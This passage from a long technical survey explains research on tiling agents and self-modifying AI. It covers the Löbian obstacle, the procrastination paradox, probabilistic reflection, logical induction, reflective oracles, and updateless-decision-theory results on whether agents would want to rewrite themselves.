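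The agent's informal reasoning depends on trust in its later self, not on the details of formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares take this as a sign that the problem extends beyond logic. Open Philanthropy asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess three MIRI papers, and some doubted that the problem would matter in practice. Soares (2016) replied for MIRI in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. One reviewer expected no such difficulty for agents that use probabilities and judge their own reliability from the kinds of evidence that humans use. Soares agreed with most of this. Another reviewer expected future agents to rely on heuristics, and Soares replied that a heuristic approximating a method that doesn't work probably won't work well either.

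The button story gives some support to the first reviewer. An agent that remembered putting off the task a thousand times would have evidence that its reasoning was faulty. The agent in the paradox has no such memory, because it faces exactly the same situation at every step.

### Seven rewrites, or a discounted goal

Fallenstein and Soares offer two partial solutions. One is the finite hierarchy of theories, with ZFC as T₀. An agent that starts in T₇ can justify seven rewrites, after which it reasons in ZFC and has to stop rewriting itself. The hierarchy also limits procrastination, because the agents in T₇ to T₁ may each leave the button for the next agent to press, but the agent in ZFC has to press it.

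An Open Philanthropy reviewer asked why this was not enough, since the designers could allow any finite number of rewrites. Soares answered that MIRI had no plan to run such agents. Its researchers wanted to understand why the best models of abstract reasoning fail when an agent reasons about itself, and allowing a large number of rewrites would only treat a symptom. This is a good reason to keep studying the problem, but it implies that running out of rewrites need not be a practical danger. The reviewer also suggested letting an agent improve its components separately, as long as each kept certain weak properties. Soares replied that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it did not help.

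The other partial solution uses Fallenstein's infinite sequence of sound theories. With these theories, an agent can trust a successor's theorem only if the theorem has the form "for all k, P(k)", where a program can check each case. The target theorem compares two utilities over an infinite future and in general doesn't have this form. Fallenstein and Soares give it this form by discounting later utility.

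Let uₜ(a) be the utility, between 0 and 1, that the agent expects at future step t if it takes action a now. Give each step a weight γₜ so that all the weights add up to a finite number c. If b is the fallback action, the target theorem becomes:

> γ₀u₀(a) + γ₁u₁(a) + … ≥ γ₀u₀(b) + γ₁u₁(b) + …

Both sums are infinite, but the theorem is equivalent to a statement about finite sums. For all M and N:

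> γ₀u₀(a) + … + γ_M u_M(a) + (the sum of all weights after step M) ≥ γ₀u₀(b) + … + γ_N u_N(b)

On the left side, action a gets the highest possible utility at every step after M, and on the right side, the fallback action gets no utility after step N. Both changes favor a, so if the target theorem is true, every finite comparison holds. Conversely, the effect of these changes approaches zero as M and N grow, so if every finite comparison holds, the target theorem is true. The sum of the weights after step M is c minus the sum of the weights up to M, so a program can check each comparison if the utilities, the weights and c are computable rational numbers.

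Suppose the button is worth 1 at every step once somebody presses it, and the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Pressing it at once scores 1. The first three steps are enough to test whether never pressing it is just as good. The left side is 0 plus the remaining weights, which add up to 1/8, and the right side is 7/8. The comparison fails, so the target theorem for never pressing the button is false, and a sound theory can't prove it. Without discounting, no finite number of steps could refute the claim that somebody will eventually press the button.

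Discounting changes the goal, however, because the agent now prefers to press the button early, even if its designers don't care when. Fallenstein and Soares state that a result like the six-line argument follows for such agents, but they omit the details for lack of space.

### Two arguments against the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is very similar to an agent with a suggester and a verifier. The main difference is that when the machine finds no proof, it keeps running along with its proof searcher, so in effect its fallback is to turn into another Gödel machine. Fallenstein and Soares argue that this leads to two difficulties.

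One problem is the Löbian obstacle. A Gödel machine can't approve a rewrite into another Gödel machine that checks proofs in the same theory, because it can't prove that this theory is consistent. It could restrict itself to successors with weaker theories, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this undesirable.

The other difficulty is that the machine must prove that a rewrite is strictly better than the fallback of carrying on as it is. If its theory were inconsistent, the machine could find a "proof" in favor of any policy, and by luck this might be the best possible one. Since the machine can't prove that its theory is consistent, it can't rule out that carrying on would lead to the best possible result, which no rewrite could strictly improve on.

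Allowing ties would not help much, because the machine would then have to prove that the rewrite was the best possible. Fallenstein and Soares's agent can avoid this difficulty by using a simple fallback, such as doing nothing, whose value does not depend on what the agent will prove later.

The second argument may not apply to some rewrites. If the machine could prove that a new version would do everything the old one would have done, only sooner and with better results, it would not matter whether their shared theory was consistent. Schmidhuber's example of a faster subroutine might be such a case. The argument is more convincing for rewrites that change what the machine does. It does not contradict Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which covers only rewrites for which the machine has found a proof. But if such proofs are rare, the machine will seldom improve itself.

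### Successors in a causal graph

Besides the soundness schema, the six-line argument needs facts about the environment, such as that the action installs the successor. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) describes environments in which an agent can prove such facts.

A causal graph is a set of nodes with arrows from causes to effects. An agent occupies a node A, receives an observation from one node and influences others. It can build a successor if one of the nodes it influences, A′, can also become an agent. To evaluate an action, the agent sets A to that action and calculates the expected utility that results in the rest of the graph.

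The successor can differ from its parent, but the parent must prove that the successor's theory is sound and that its fallback policy is good enough. The parent must also prove that the successor takes an action other than its fallback only when the successor has a proof that the action is at least as good.

Soares begins with the assumption that the parent's action is certain to install the successor, then drops it, since a cosmic ray, a hardware fault or another agent could interfere. The parent then needs to prove only that

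> (chance of failure) × (expected utility after a failure) + (chance of success) × (expected utility if the successor uses its fallback) ≥ expected utility of the parent's fallback.

Suppose the dam program's fallback has an expected utility of 0.90, the successor's fallback has 0.92, and a failed installation has 0. The parent can then approve the installation only if it can prove that the chance of success is at least about 98%.

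Soares's example of a suitable environment is Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can build, inspect, destroy and program other robots. Its causal graph has nodes for every square and every robot at each time step, and more nodes for each tick of a robot's processor. A robot that knows the rules of Botworld can prove that a certain command will program its neighbor as intended. The dam program would have to prove similar facts about a physical computer and a river. Soares also still requires the soundness schema, so translating the problem into causal graphs does not remove the Löbian obstacle.

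### Reflection in a proof assistant

A *proof assistant* is a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks them. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, used one to implement part of the reasoning that a self-modifying agent would need. HOL stands for higher-order logic, the logic their proof assistant uses. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein thought researchers working only on the theory might misjudge where the engineering difficulties were.

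Fallenstein and Kumar worked with a description of HOL inside HOL. They call the described logic "inner HOL" and the logic used to describe it "outer HOL". They wanted outer HOL to prove statements of the form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ". Kumar and others had already shown that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL, meaning every structure that satisfies its axioms. The new software builds a model in which φ means the same as it does in outer HOL. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in this model and therefore holds in outer HOL.

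By Gödel's second theorem, outer HOL needs an assumption that inner HOL lacks. Fallenstein and Kumar assume a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*, an infinite size so large that the usual operations of set theory cannot reach it from smaller sets. This assumption supports only one step of trust, because proofs in inner HOL can't use it. If outer HOL assumes n + 1 such cardinals, it can justify trust in inner HOL proofs that assume n of them.

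To get beyond a fixed number of steps, Fallenstein and Kumar implemented *model polymorphism*, which is related to Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. If every version must keep the same replacement mechanism, the designers need to verify that mechanism only once. The problem is harder if new versions can also change the mechanism.

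Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The system installs v only if it has a proof in inner HOL of this statement:

> For every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v).

Given this proof, the designers can conclude in outer HOL that Safe(t, v) holds if there are t + 1 such cardinals, one more than the proof itself needed. But the current version is safe for t + 1 updates if it is otherwise safe and every version it installs is safe for t updates. So with t + 1 cardinals, the designers can show that the current version is safe for t + 1 updates. The system requires the same kind of statement of a new version, so the new version can use the same argument for the version after it. To show that the first version is safe for any number of updates, the designers must assume that there are t nested cardinals for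 every t. This follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a stronger assumption that set theorists also study.

Fallenstein and Kumar compare their approach with Milawa, a theorem prover that can replace its entire proof checker. Milawa requires a proof that the new checker accepts only theorems that the old one could also have proved, but it does not require a proof that either checker is sound. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest that an extensible version of HOL could instead accept any new checker that it can prove sound, even if the new checker proves more than the old one.

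One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on an actual self-updating program, and that they appeared to have no program for checking inner HOL proofs within HOL, which such an application would need. Soares agreed. The Future of Life Institute supported the next stage with a $36,750 grant to Kumar, titled *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*. The plan was to build a Botworld robot, with a suggester and a verifier, that could turn itself into a provably safe robot of the same design.

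Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) reported on the project in slides with the same title. They had written a formal description of Botworld, designed the agent and proved part of its correctness. But the suggester's proofs had to include a copy of Botworld, the utility function and the machinery for model polymorphism, and their earlier software's running time grew faster than the number of definitions. The project still looked possible, but would take more work than they had expected. They estimated four person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the tools it relied on.

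Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes a working system with a more limited aim. It is a stack of interpreters, programs that run other programs, in which each level can change the rules of the level below. A program called a *gate* accepts a change only with a computer-checked proof that everything the old rules could evaluate still gives the same result. For example, it accepts a rule that gives the previously meaningless "2 applied to 3 and 4" the value 2 × 3 × 4, but rejects one that would double every numerical result. The gate's own rules can also change if the gate one level up approves. As in Milawa, each proof compares the new version with the old one, so the system doesn't have to trust proofs that a successor will find later. This keeps existing programs working, but the dam program would need a proof about the water level, including in situations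 its old version handled badly.

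## Replacing truth with probability, from 2013

Several critics expected the Löbian obstacle to matter less for an agent that reasons with probabilities. Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, brought such an idea to a week-long MIRI workshop with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the group spent the week proving that successive versions failed, then found a promising one a day after the workshop was due to end. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Although a theory cannot contain its own truth predicate, it can contain a probability function that is accurate about itself to within an arbitrarily small error.

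### Self-knowledge with a margin of error

The construction starts with a theory T, such as ZFC, and adds a symbol P to its language so that its sentences can mention probabilities. ℙ(φ) is the probability of φ, and P(⌜φ⌝) is the expression inside the language that should denote this number. The function ℙ must be *coherent*, which means that theorems of T have probability 1, contradictions have probability 0, equivalent sentences have the same probability, and ℙ(φ) = ℙ(φ ∧ ψ) + ℙ(φ ∧ ¬ψ) for all φ and ψ, where ∧ means "and".

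Coherence alone doesn't connect ℙ with P. As *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* points out, a coherent function could give φ probability 1 and also give probability 1 to the false sentence "P(⌜φ⌝) is not 1". The obvious remedy is to require, for all sentences φ and all fractions a and b:

> a < ℙ(φ) < b if and only if ℙ(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1

No coherent function satisfies this requirement. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) < 1". If ℙ(G) is less than 1, then by the requirement "P(⌜G⌝) < 1" has probability 1. G is equivalent to that sentence, so ℙ(G) is also 1, which is a contradiction. If ℙ(G) is 1, then "P(⌜G⌝) < 1" also has probability 1, so by the other half of the requirement ℙ(G) is less than 1, which is again a contradiction.

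Christiano and colleagues keep only one direction, the *reflection condition*:

> If a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

A weaker form of the converse follows. If the sentence "a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b" has positive probability, then ℙ(φ) lies between a and b, inclusive. So ℙ's information about its own values can be as precise as you like, but not always exact. One co-author compared this limitation to programming, where nobody should rely on exact comparisons between rounded decimal numbers.

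### "My probability is below one half"

By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence H that T proves equivalent to "P(⌜H⌝) < 1/2", the claim that H itself has probability below one half.

If ℙ(H) were below 1/2, the reflection condition would give "P(⌜H⌝) < 1/2" probability 1. That sentence is equivalent to H, so ℙ(H) would also be 1, a contradiction. If ℙ(H) were above 1/2, the condition would give "P(⌜H⌝) > 1/2" probability 1. That sentence implies that H is false, so ℙ(H) would be 0, again a contradiction. So ℙ(H) must be exactly 1/2.

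That value causes no contradiction, because the reflection condition covers only intervals that extend to both sides of it. A reasoner with these probabilities is certain that P(⌜H⌝) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and also between 0.499999 and 0.500001. It gives a 50% chance that P(⌜H⌝) is very slightly below 1/2, which is what H states, and a 50% chance that it is exactly 1/2 or very slightly above. Any difference from 1/2 is smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. T can't rule out such differences, for the same reason that PA can't rule out nonstandard numbers.

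H also shows why a fixed-point theorem applies. Suppose somebody announces a probability x for H, and a reasoner believes it up to an arbitrarily small error. The reasoner must give H probability 1 if x is below 1/2 and 0 if x is above 1/2, but any probability from 0 to 1 is allowed if x is exactly 1/2. On a graph of the allowed probabilities against x, the line runs along the top, drops vertically at x = 1/2, and continues along the bottom. The vertical part crosses the diagonal, where the reasoner's probability equals the announced one. With exact self-knowledge, H would be false at x = 1/2, so the graph would have a gap instead of a vertical part and would never meet the diagonal.

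The general proof treats all sentences at once. For each coherent function Q, it considers the set of coherent functions that give probability 1 to every true statement of the form "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b" about Q. This set is never empty, and it contains any average of two of its members. As Q changes, the sets change without the gaps that exact self-knowledge would create. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that some function belongs to its own set and so satisfies the reflection condition.

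Kakutani's theorem doesn't provide a way to find the function, and no program can compute such a function. If a program could calculate ℙ(φ) to any precision, you could run it on any sentence until the result ruled out either 0 or 1. It would never rule out 1 for a theorem of T, or 0 for a sentence that T refutes. The program would therefore separate the theorems of T from the sentences T refutes, which no program can do for theories like PA.

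*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* presents the next best result, obtained with Sam Eisenstat. A number is *limit-computable* if a program can produce a series of approximations that eventually settle on it, though there may be no way to tell when they are close. The construction first checks whether T proves that its probabilities will not take certain values. If it finds such a proof, it outputs exactly those values. A consistent T therefore has no such proof, and the construction can go on to output probabilities that satisfy the reflection condition for their own definition. The drawback for self-modifying agents is that T can prove very little about the probabilities the agent would use.

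Although the reflection condition holds for each sentence, ℙ can't assign probability 1 to the general statement that it is coherent and satisfies the condition, because a contradiction would follow. Later work showed that it can't assign the general statement any positive probability. This ruled out a plan to let an agent learn to trust itself by treating its successes as evidence. A weaker condition, which concerns only averages, avoids the problem. A proof from December 2015 gives a probability function whose expectations about its own expectations are accurate for some quantities, and which assigns probability 1 to that accuracy.

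### Löb's theorem fails

In April 2013, Stuart Armstrong examined whether Löb's theorem would hold if high probability replaced provability. With □[r]φ standing for "P(⌜φ⌝) ≥ r", the probabilistic version of the theorem would be that if T proves □[r]φ → φ for some r above 0, T also proves φ.

The usual proof breaks down at the third derivability condition, □φ → □□φ. Because ℙ knows its own values only approximately, the condition becomes

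> □[r]φ → □[s]□[r − ε]φ

for any s below 1 and any positive ε. If φ has probability at least 0.9, for example, it is almost certain that φ has probability at least 0.899. The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → φ. In the probabilistic version, L is equivalent to □[r]L → φ, but the argument establishes only □[r + ε]L → φ. This is weaker, because it applies only when L is slightly more probable, and the proof can't continue.

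Armstrong also found a counterexample, so no other proof can succeed. Let φ be a contradiction. T proves ¬φ, and therefore proves that ¬φ has probability at least 0.95. If T also proves that the probabilities of φ and ¬φ add up to 1, it proves that φ has probability at most 0.05, and so that "φ has probability at least 0.9" is false. A false statement implies everything, so T proves □[0.9]φ → φ without proving φ. PA can't do the same with provability, because it can't prove that any sentence is unprovable.

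The agent with the two registers could not prove that its child would never find a proof that 3 and 5 were the right numbers. If the child acted on probabilities of at least 0.9 instead of proofs, the agent could prove that the child would not choose 3 and 5 on that basis.

Armstrong concluded that identical probabilistic systems could trust each other to within an arbitrarily small margin. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* likewise states that there is no Löbian obstacle to probabilistic self-trust. But in July 2015, a list of open problems on GreaterWrong still described it as unknown whether Christiano's system overcame the obstacle. The failure of Löb's theorem removes one obstacle to trust, but a parent still needs a reason to believe that its child's confident conclusions are usually true, including those the parent can't check.

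Losing Löb's theorem also removes a way for programs to prove that they will cooperate with each other. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* offers a partial replacement based on James Payor's result that if a theory proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, it proves φ. The argument takes four steps.

1. φ implies □φ → φ, so □φ implies □(□φ → φ).
2. By the assumption, □φ therefore implies φ.
3. Since the theory proves □φ → φ, it also proves □(□φ → φ).
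4. By the assumption again, φ follows.

This proof needs only that theorems have high probability and that if φ provably implies ψ, then ψ is provably at least as probable as φ. It doesn't use □φ → □□φ, as Löb's proof does. The same threshold can therefore be used throughout. The remaining question in the post is whether a theory can consistently contain these rules about its own probabilities.

### The button stays up again

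Fallenstein proved that Christiano's system fails on a probabilistic version of the procrastination paradox. A simple version of the argument uses an endless series of agents that want somebody to press a button, no matter when. Let Eₙ be the sentence "somebody presses the button after step n". The agent at step n waits if ℙ(Eₙ) is at least 0.9, and otherwise presses.

Suppose ℙ(Eₙ) were below 0.9 for some n. Any press after step n + 1 is also a press after step n, so ℙ(Eₙ₊₁) is at most ℙ(Eₙ) and is also below 0.9. By the reflection condition, it is then certain that P(⌜Eₙ₊₁⌝) is below 0.9, and therefore that the agent at step n + 1 will press. But then ℙ(Eₙ) is 1, which contradicts the assumption.

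So ℙ(Eₙ) is at least 0.9 at every step, and every agent waits, so none ever presses the button. The same happens with a threshold of 0.999.

The paradox would disappear if the agents knew that the world would end at a certain step, because the last agent would know that nobody could press the button later, and would press it. Some researchers therefore find it hard to take the paradox seriously as a practical danger. Others reply that a person would immediately see that the button needs pressing, even in an infinite world, so a theory that doesn't imply this is missing something about good reasoning.

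### Prices for unproved sentences

Christiano's function gives a final probability to every sentence and can't be computed. A real agent has to act before its calculations are finished, and to revise its probabilities as it proves more theorems. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed a method for this called *logical induction*.

A market in mathematical sentences can assign them probabilities. A share in φ pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 0.7. A slow theorem prover publishes new theorems every day, and traders buy and sell according to fixed programs. The market is a *logical inductor* if, as Levine puts it, no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit. "Polynomial-time" means that the number of steps the trader's program takes on day n is at most some fixed power of n. "Bounded risk" means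 that the trader's possible losses are limited, however the sentences that are still open turn out.

Suppose a program always prints a 7, and no short proof of this exists. If the market keeps pricing "the program's millionth output is a 7" and similar sentences at 50 cents, a trader can notice the pattern and buy them all. Each time the theorem prover proves one, the trader gains 50 cents. To prevent unlimited gains, the market must raise its prices for these sentences toward a dollar, possibly long before the proofs arrive.

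Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that produces such prices. It runs more and more traders, gives each a limited budget, and every day looks for prices at which their combined orders would make almost no profit in any outcome. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. A program can find them by searching, because the traders trade only finitely many sentences on a given day and approximate prices suffice. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Its prices converge to a coherent probability function, which no program can compute.

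The market also handles sentences about its own prices. Let Hₙ be "the price of Hₙ on day n is below 50 cents". If the price stayed well below 50 cents day after day, these sentences would all be true, and a trader could profit by buying them. If it stayed well above, a trader could profit by selling. So the price of Hₙ on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows.

### Trust in later prices

The soundness schema, □φ → φ, expresses trust in whatever a theory proves. Logical inductors have a probabilistic counterpart. Suppose the market on day n could learn that on a certain later day, f(n), the price of the sentence φₙ would be above pₙ. According to the *self-trust theorem*, its present price for φₙ given that information would be at least about pₙ. In symbols:

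> 𝔼ₙ[ 1(φₙ) · Ind(ℙ_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ) ] ≳ pₙ · 𝔼ₙ[ Ind(ℙ_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ) ]

Here 𝔼ₙ is the expected value according to the prices on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is 0 if the later price is at most pₙ and rises smoothly to 1 over a narrow band above pₙ. The sign ≳ means the left side may be less than the right side, but only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows.

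The smooth rise is needed because of sentences like "my price on day f(n) is at most 50 cents". If that price were even slightly above 50 cents, the sentence would be false, so with a sharp threshold the market should not trust its later price. The smooth version gives hardly any weight to prices that close to the threshold.

The theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle. Suppose φₙ is the statement "the nth plan for the gates keeps the water below the line". The dam program can expect a later price of 95 cents for φₙ to be a good guide to the plan's safety, without knowing which calculations will produce that price.

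However, the theorem guarantees only that the error vanishes eventually, and gives no date by which it will be small. You could replace the prices on the first million days with arbitrary numbers and still have a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a limited number of days. So if the dam program has to decide on day 400 whether to install a successor, the theorem doesn't rule out that its trust on that day is badly misplaced.

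LessWrong lists two attempts from 2018 by a contributor called Diffractor to build tiling agents with this kind of reasoning: *Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard* (June) and *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (August). As the titles suggest, neither was a finished design.

One general difficulty is that an agent must also evaluate actions it won't take. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* described an example in 2013. Let G be the sentence "my probability is below 0.1", which has probability 0.1. An agent can choose B and receive 5, or choose A and receive 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true. Choosing A is worth 9 on average. But the agent may be certain that it will choose B and believe that G would probably be true if it chose A. It then values A at less than 5 and chooses B, as it expected. The reflection condition doesn't correct this mistake, because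 it places no limits on beliefs about the consequences of an action with probability zero.

Logical inductors have a similar weakness. If an agent never installs a particular successor, traders never collect on bets about what would happen if it did, so a bad price can persist. Making the agent occasionally try every action would provide the missing evidence, but installing untested successors at random would put its goal at risk. Tiling theorems for expected-utility agents followed in 2025.

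### Oracles that may toss a coin

In 2015, Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced *reflective oracles*, which apply the idea behind Christiano's function to programs. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions a program can't answer by calculation. A halting oracle can tell whether an ordinary program will stop, but it can't do this for every program that uses it, because Turing's argument would apply again. A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that use it, by answering at random in the cases that would lead to a contradiction.

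Each question concerns a program M that can make random choices, an input, and a number p. The question is whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes. If it is less, the oracle answers no. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. (If M might run forever, the oracle divides the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1 in some consistent way.)

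A program can query the oracle about whether its own output will be 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above 1/2, the answer would be yes and the program would always output 0. If it were below 1/2, the answer would be no and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability is exactly 1/2, and the oracle answers yes half the time. This program is the counterpart of the sentence "My probability is below one half."

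Reflective oracles are also vulnerable to the procrastination paradox. Let program Bᵢ output 1 if agent i presses the button or if Bᵢ₊₁ outputs 1. An oracle can consistently treat every Bᵢ as certain to output 1 even if no agent ever presses the button, because each program only refers to the next. Fallenstein suggested allowing only goals for which sufficiently late actions make little difference, similar to the discounted goals of Fallenstein and Soares.

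*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists, although no program can compute one exactly. The grain of truth problem arises when players try to learn each other's strategies. A player can learn to predict an opponent if it initially gave the opponent's actual strategy positive probability. But an opponent that is also learning may have a best strategy more complicated than any the player considered.

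Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues give a more complete solution in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024). They use a reflective oracle to define a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for players who believe their opponents come from this class. They also construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. Both constructions are limit-computable.

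The players must all use the same oracle, which is a substantial assumption because different reflective oracles can answer the same question differently. Suppose two dams on one river must not release water in the same hour. Either could go first, and some oracles predict one order while others predict the reverse. If the programs at the two dams used different oracles, each might expect the other to wait, and both might release water at once.

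Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies a predictor that includes itself among the hypotheses it considers. An ordinary ideal predictor can't do this. If it combines all computable hypotheses about a sequence of bits, the combination is no longer computable, and adding an ordinary oracle only moves the same problem to a higher level. With a reflective oracle O, there is a predictor ξ in the class that satisfies

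> ξ(σ) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(σ)

for every hypothesis ν in the class and every finite sequence σ. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest description of ν. A hypothesis with a ten-bit description can therefore never give the observed sequence more than 1,024 times the probability that ξ gave it.

Because ξ belongs to the class, a hypothesis can use ξ's forecasts. Suppose every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, and the other bits follow no computable rule. Kusum constructs a hypothesis that predicts the repeated bits correctly and copies ξ's forecasts for the rest. The inequality limits how much worse ξ can do than this hypothesis, so ξ must learn the repetition. The standard predictor, which has no reflective oracle, can fail to learn this pattern. Kusum also constructs an optimal predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis in the class.

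*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends self-prediction to agents that act. The agents form beliefs about universes that contain them, and predict both their own actions and their observations. With reflective oracles, they can consider every computable universe and still make consistent predictions about one another, even though each is predicting the others' predictions.

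These agents treat their own choices as evidence. In one example, two copies of an agent must each decide whether to cooperate, and each would gain by defecting if the other's choice were fixed. An agent that recognizes the similarity expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. A dam program with this ability could predict a similar successor well. But it might correctly predict that the successor will pursue a different goal, so accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that the goal is kept.

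## Expected-utility agents with no wish to rewrite themselves, 2024 and 2025

An agent that can predict its successor may still prefer a different one. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define one agent as trusting another if, given the opportunity, it does not prefer to modify the other. The two agents can be the same program at different times. A design tiles if its earlier versions never prefer to modify the later ones.

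The parent with the two registers had to prove, in its own theory, that whatever its child did would be safe. The new agents only compare expected utilities, and the researchers prove, from outside the agent, that no rewrite scores higher than the best ordinary action. Their theorems therefore address whether an agent would want to keep its goal, not whether it could prove that a particular successor will keep it.

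In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski (2024) invited others to join this work and explained in the discussion why the Löbian approach had lost its appeal. Probabilistic results seemed strong enough, their solutions looked less suspicious, and Demski thought expected utility describes agents better than proof does. Demski wanted researchers to prove that a whole system has certain safety properties and will keep them, rather than have an agent prove a safety condition for every action. They would then check what happens when the assumptions hold only approximately. Armstrong's earlier result about probabilities had not supplied a tiling theorem. James Payor continued to work with proofs, and *Working through a small tiling result* appeared two months after *Understanding Trust*.

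A commenter asked whether researchers could assume a learning algorithm that stays fixed while the system it trains becomes powerful. Demski answered that if the designers don't know what the system has learned, they can't rule out that it contains agents with their own preferences about self-improvement. Designers who never plan to let an AI rewrite itself also have a reason to want safety measures that it would choose to keep, because otherwise they have to make sure it never gets a chance to remove them.

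### Rewrites as changes to a table

Demski and colleagues treat a policy as a table in which each row gives the agent's action for one possible observation. The observation includes whatever the agent remembers. Some actions are *self-modifying*, meaning that they overwrite other rows of the table as well as affecting the world. Each has an ordinary counterpart that looks the same from outside but overwrites nothing, as when a robot only pretends to solder its own circuits.

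The *effective policy* is what remains after all the rewriting. To find it, replace a self-modifying action with its twin, write its changes into the table, and repeat until no self-modifying actions are left. Suppose the dam program can prepare for a flood alarm on a calm morning:

| Observation | Policy | Effective policy |
|---|---|---|
| Calm morning | Install the rule "at an alarm, open gate 2" | Pretend to install the rule |
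| Flood alarm | Wait for the operator | Open gate 2 |

Both policies produce the same outward behavior. Demski and colleagues assume that this procedure always ends and gives a single result. That excludes rewrites that undo each other forever or whose outcome depends on their order. Every rewrite also always succeeds, and what it changes cannot depend on the current contents of the table.

### Updateless decision theory

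Many decision rules give an agent a reason to rewrite itself. A standard example is *counterfactual mugging*, in which Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads.

Before the coin flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of half of $100 minus half of $10, or $45. But once the coin lands heads, an agent that updates its beliefs sees only a loss of $10 and refuses. If it could rewrite itself before the flip, it would turn itself into an agent that pays.

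Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* (UDT), from 2009, removes this reason for a rewrite. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation, so it pays. It can also make believable threats, if committing to them was worthwhile from the start, without having to rewrite itself to value revenge the way the agent in Shulman's exception to Omohundro's argument had to.

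UDT has two versions, which both calculate expected utility from the agent's original beliefs:

```
UDT 1.0:  at observation o, take the action a
          with the highest E[ u | I do a at o ]

UDT 1.1:  adopt the whole policy π
          with the highest E[ u | my policy is π ]
```

Version 1.0 chooses one row of the table at a time, and version 1.1 chooses the whole table at once. Dai introduced version 1.1 in 2010 because an agent using version 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself.

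In an example from *Understanding Trust*, an agent must press a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and has it choose again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and presses green twice. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent's other instance presses red with probability q, whatever this one does. Red is then worth 5q dollars and green 10(1 − q), so red is better when q is greater than 2/3. If q is 0.8, red is worth $4 and green $2. Both instances may reason this way and end up with $5 instead of $10.

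Such an agent would want to rewrite itself. An action that presses green now and forces the other instance to press green is worth $10, while pressing red is worth at most $5. So UDT 1.0 tiles only if something rules out traps of this kind. (If the agent could not tell the first choice from the second, both would be the same row of the table, and UDT 1.0 would choose green.)

### Fairness and coordination

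The first theorem needs one assumption, *policy fairness*, which means that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Under this assumption, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy.

The proof compares any self-modifying policy with its effective policy. The effective policy contains no rewrites, so it is its own effective policy. By fairness, the two have the same expected utility, so for every self-modifying policy there is an equally good one that doesn't change the program. The agent may still rewrite itself when there is a tie, but it expects to gain nothing by doing so.

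The assumption of policy fairness is close to the theorem's conclusion, since it states that rewriting is worth no more than acting directly. Demski and colleagues argue that any tiling theorem needs some such assumption, because an environment could punish agents for not rewriting themselves. They consider it fair to punish an agent for walking east, because it could walk another way, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++ instead of Python.

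The assumption also leaves out a common reason to change a program, which is to make it faster. Schmidhuber's faster subroutine, for example, gives the same answers with less computing. In the table model, an agent looks up its action instantly, so speed has no value. The theorem therefore does not apply to a dam program that would rewrite itself to finish its calculations before the water arrives.

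Another reason Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying is that UDT 1.1 chooses every response in one enormous calculation, so no earlier decision-maker has to trust a later one. This violates the Vingean principle. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, tiling results based on reflective oracles would have the same defect, because an agent with such an oracle can see the output of any computation in advance, including its successor's.

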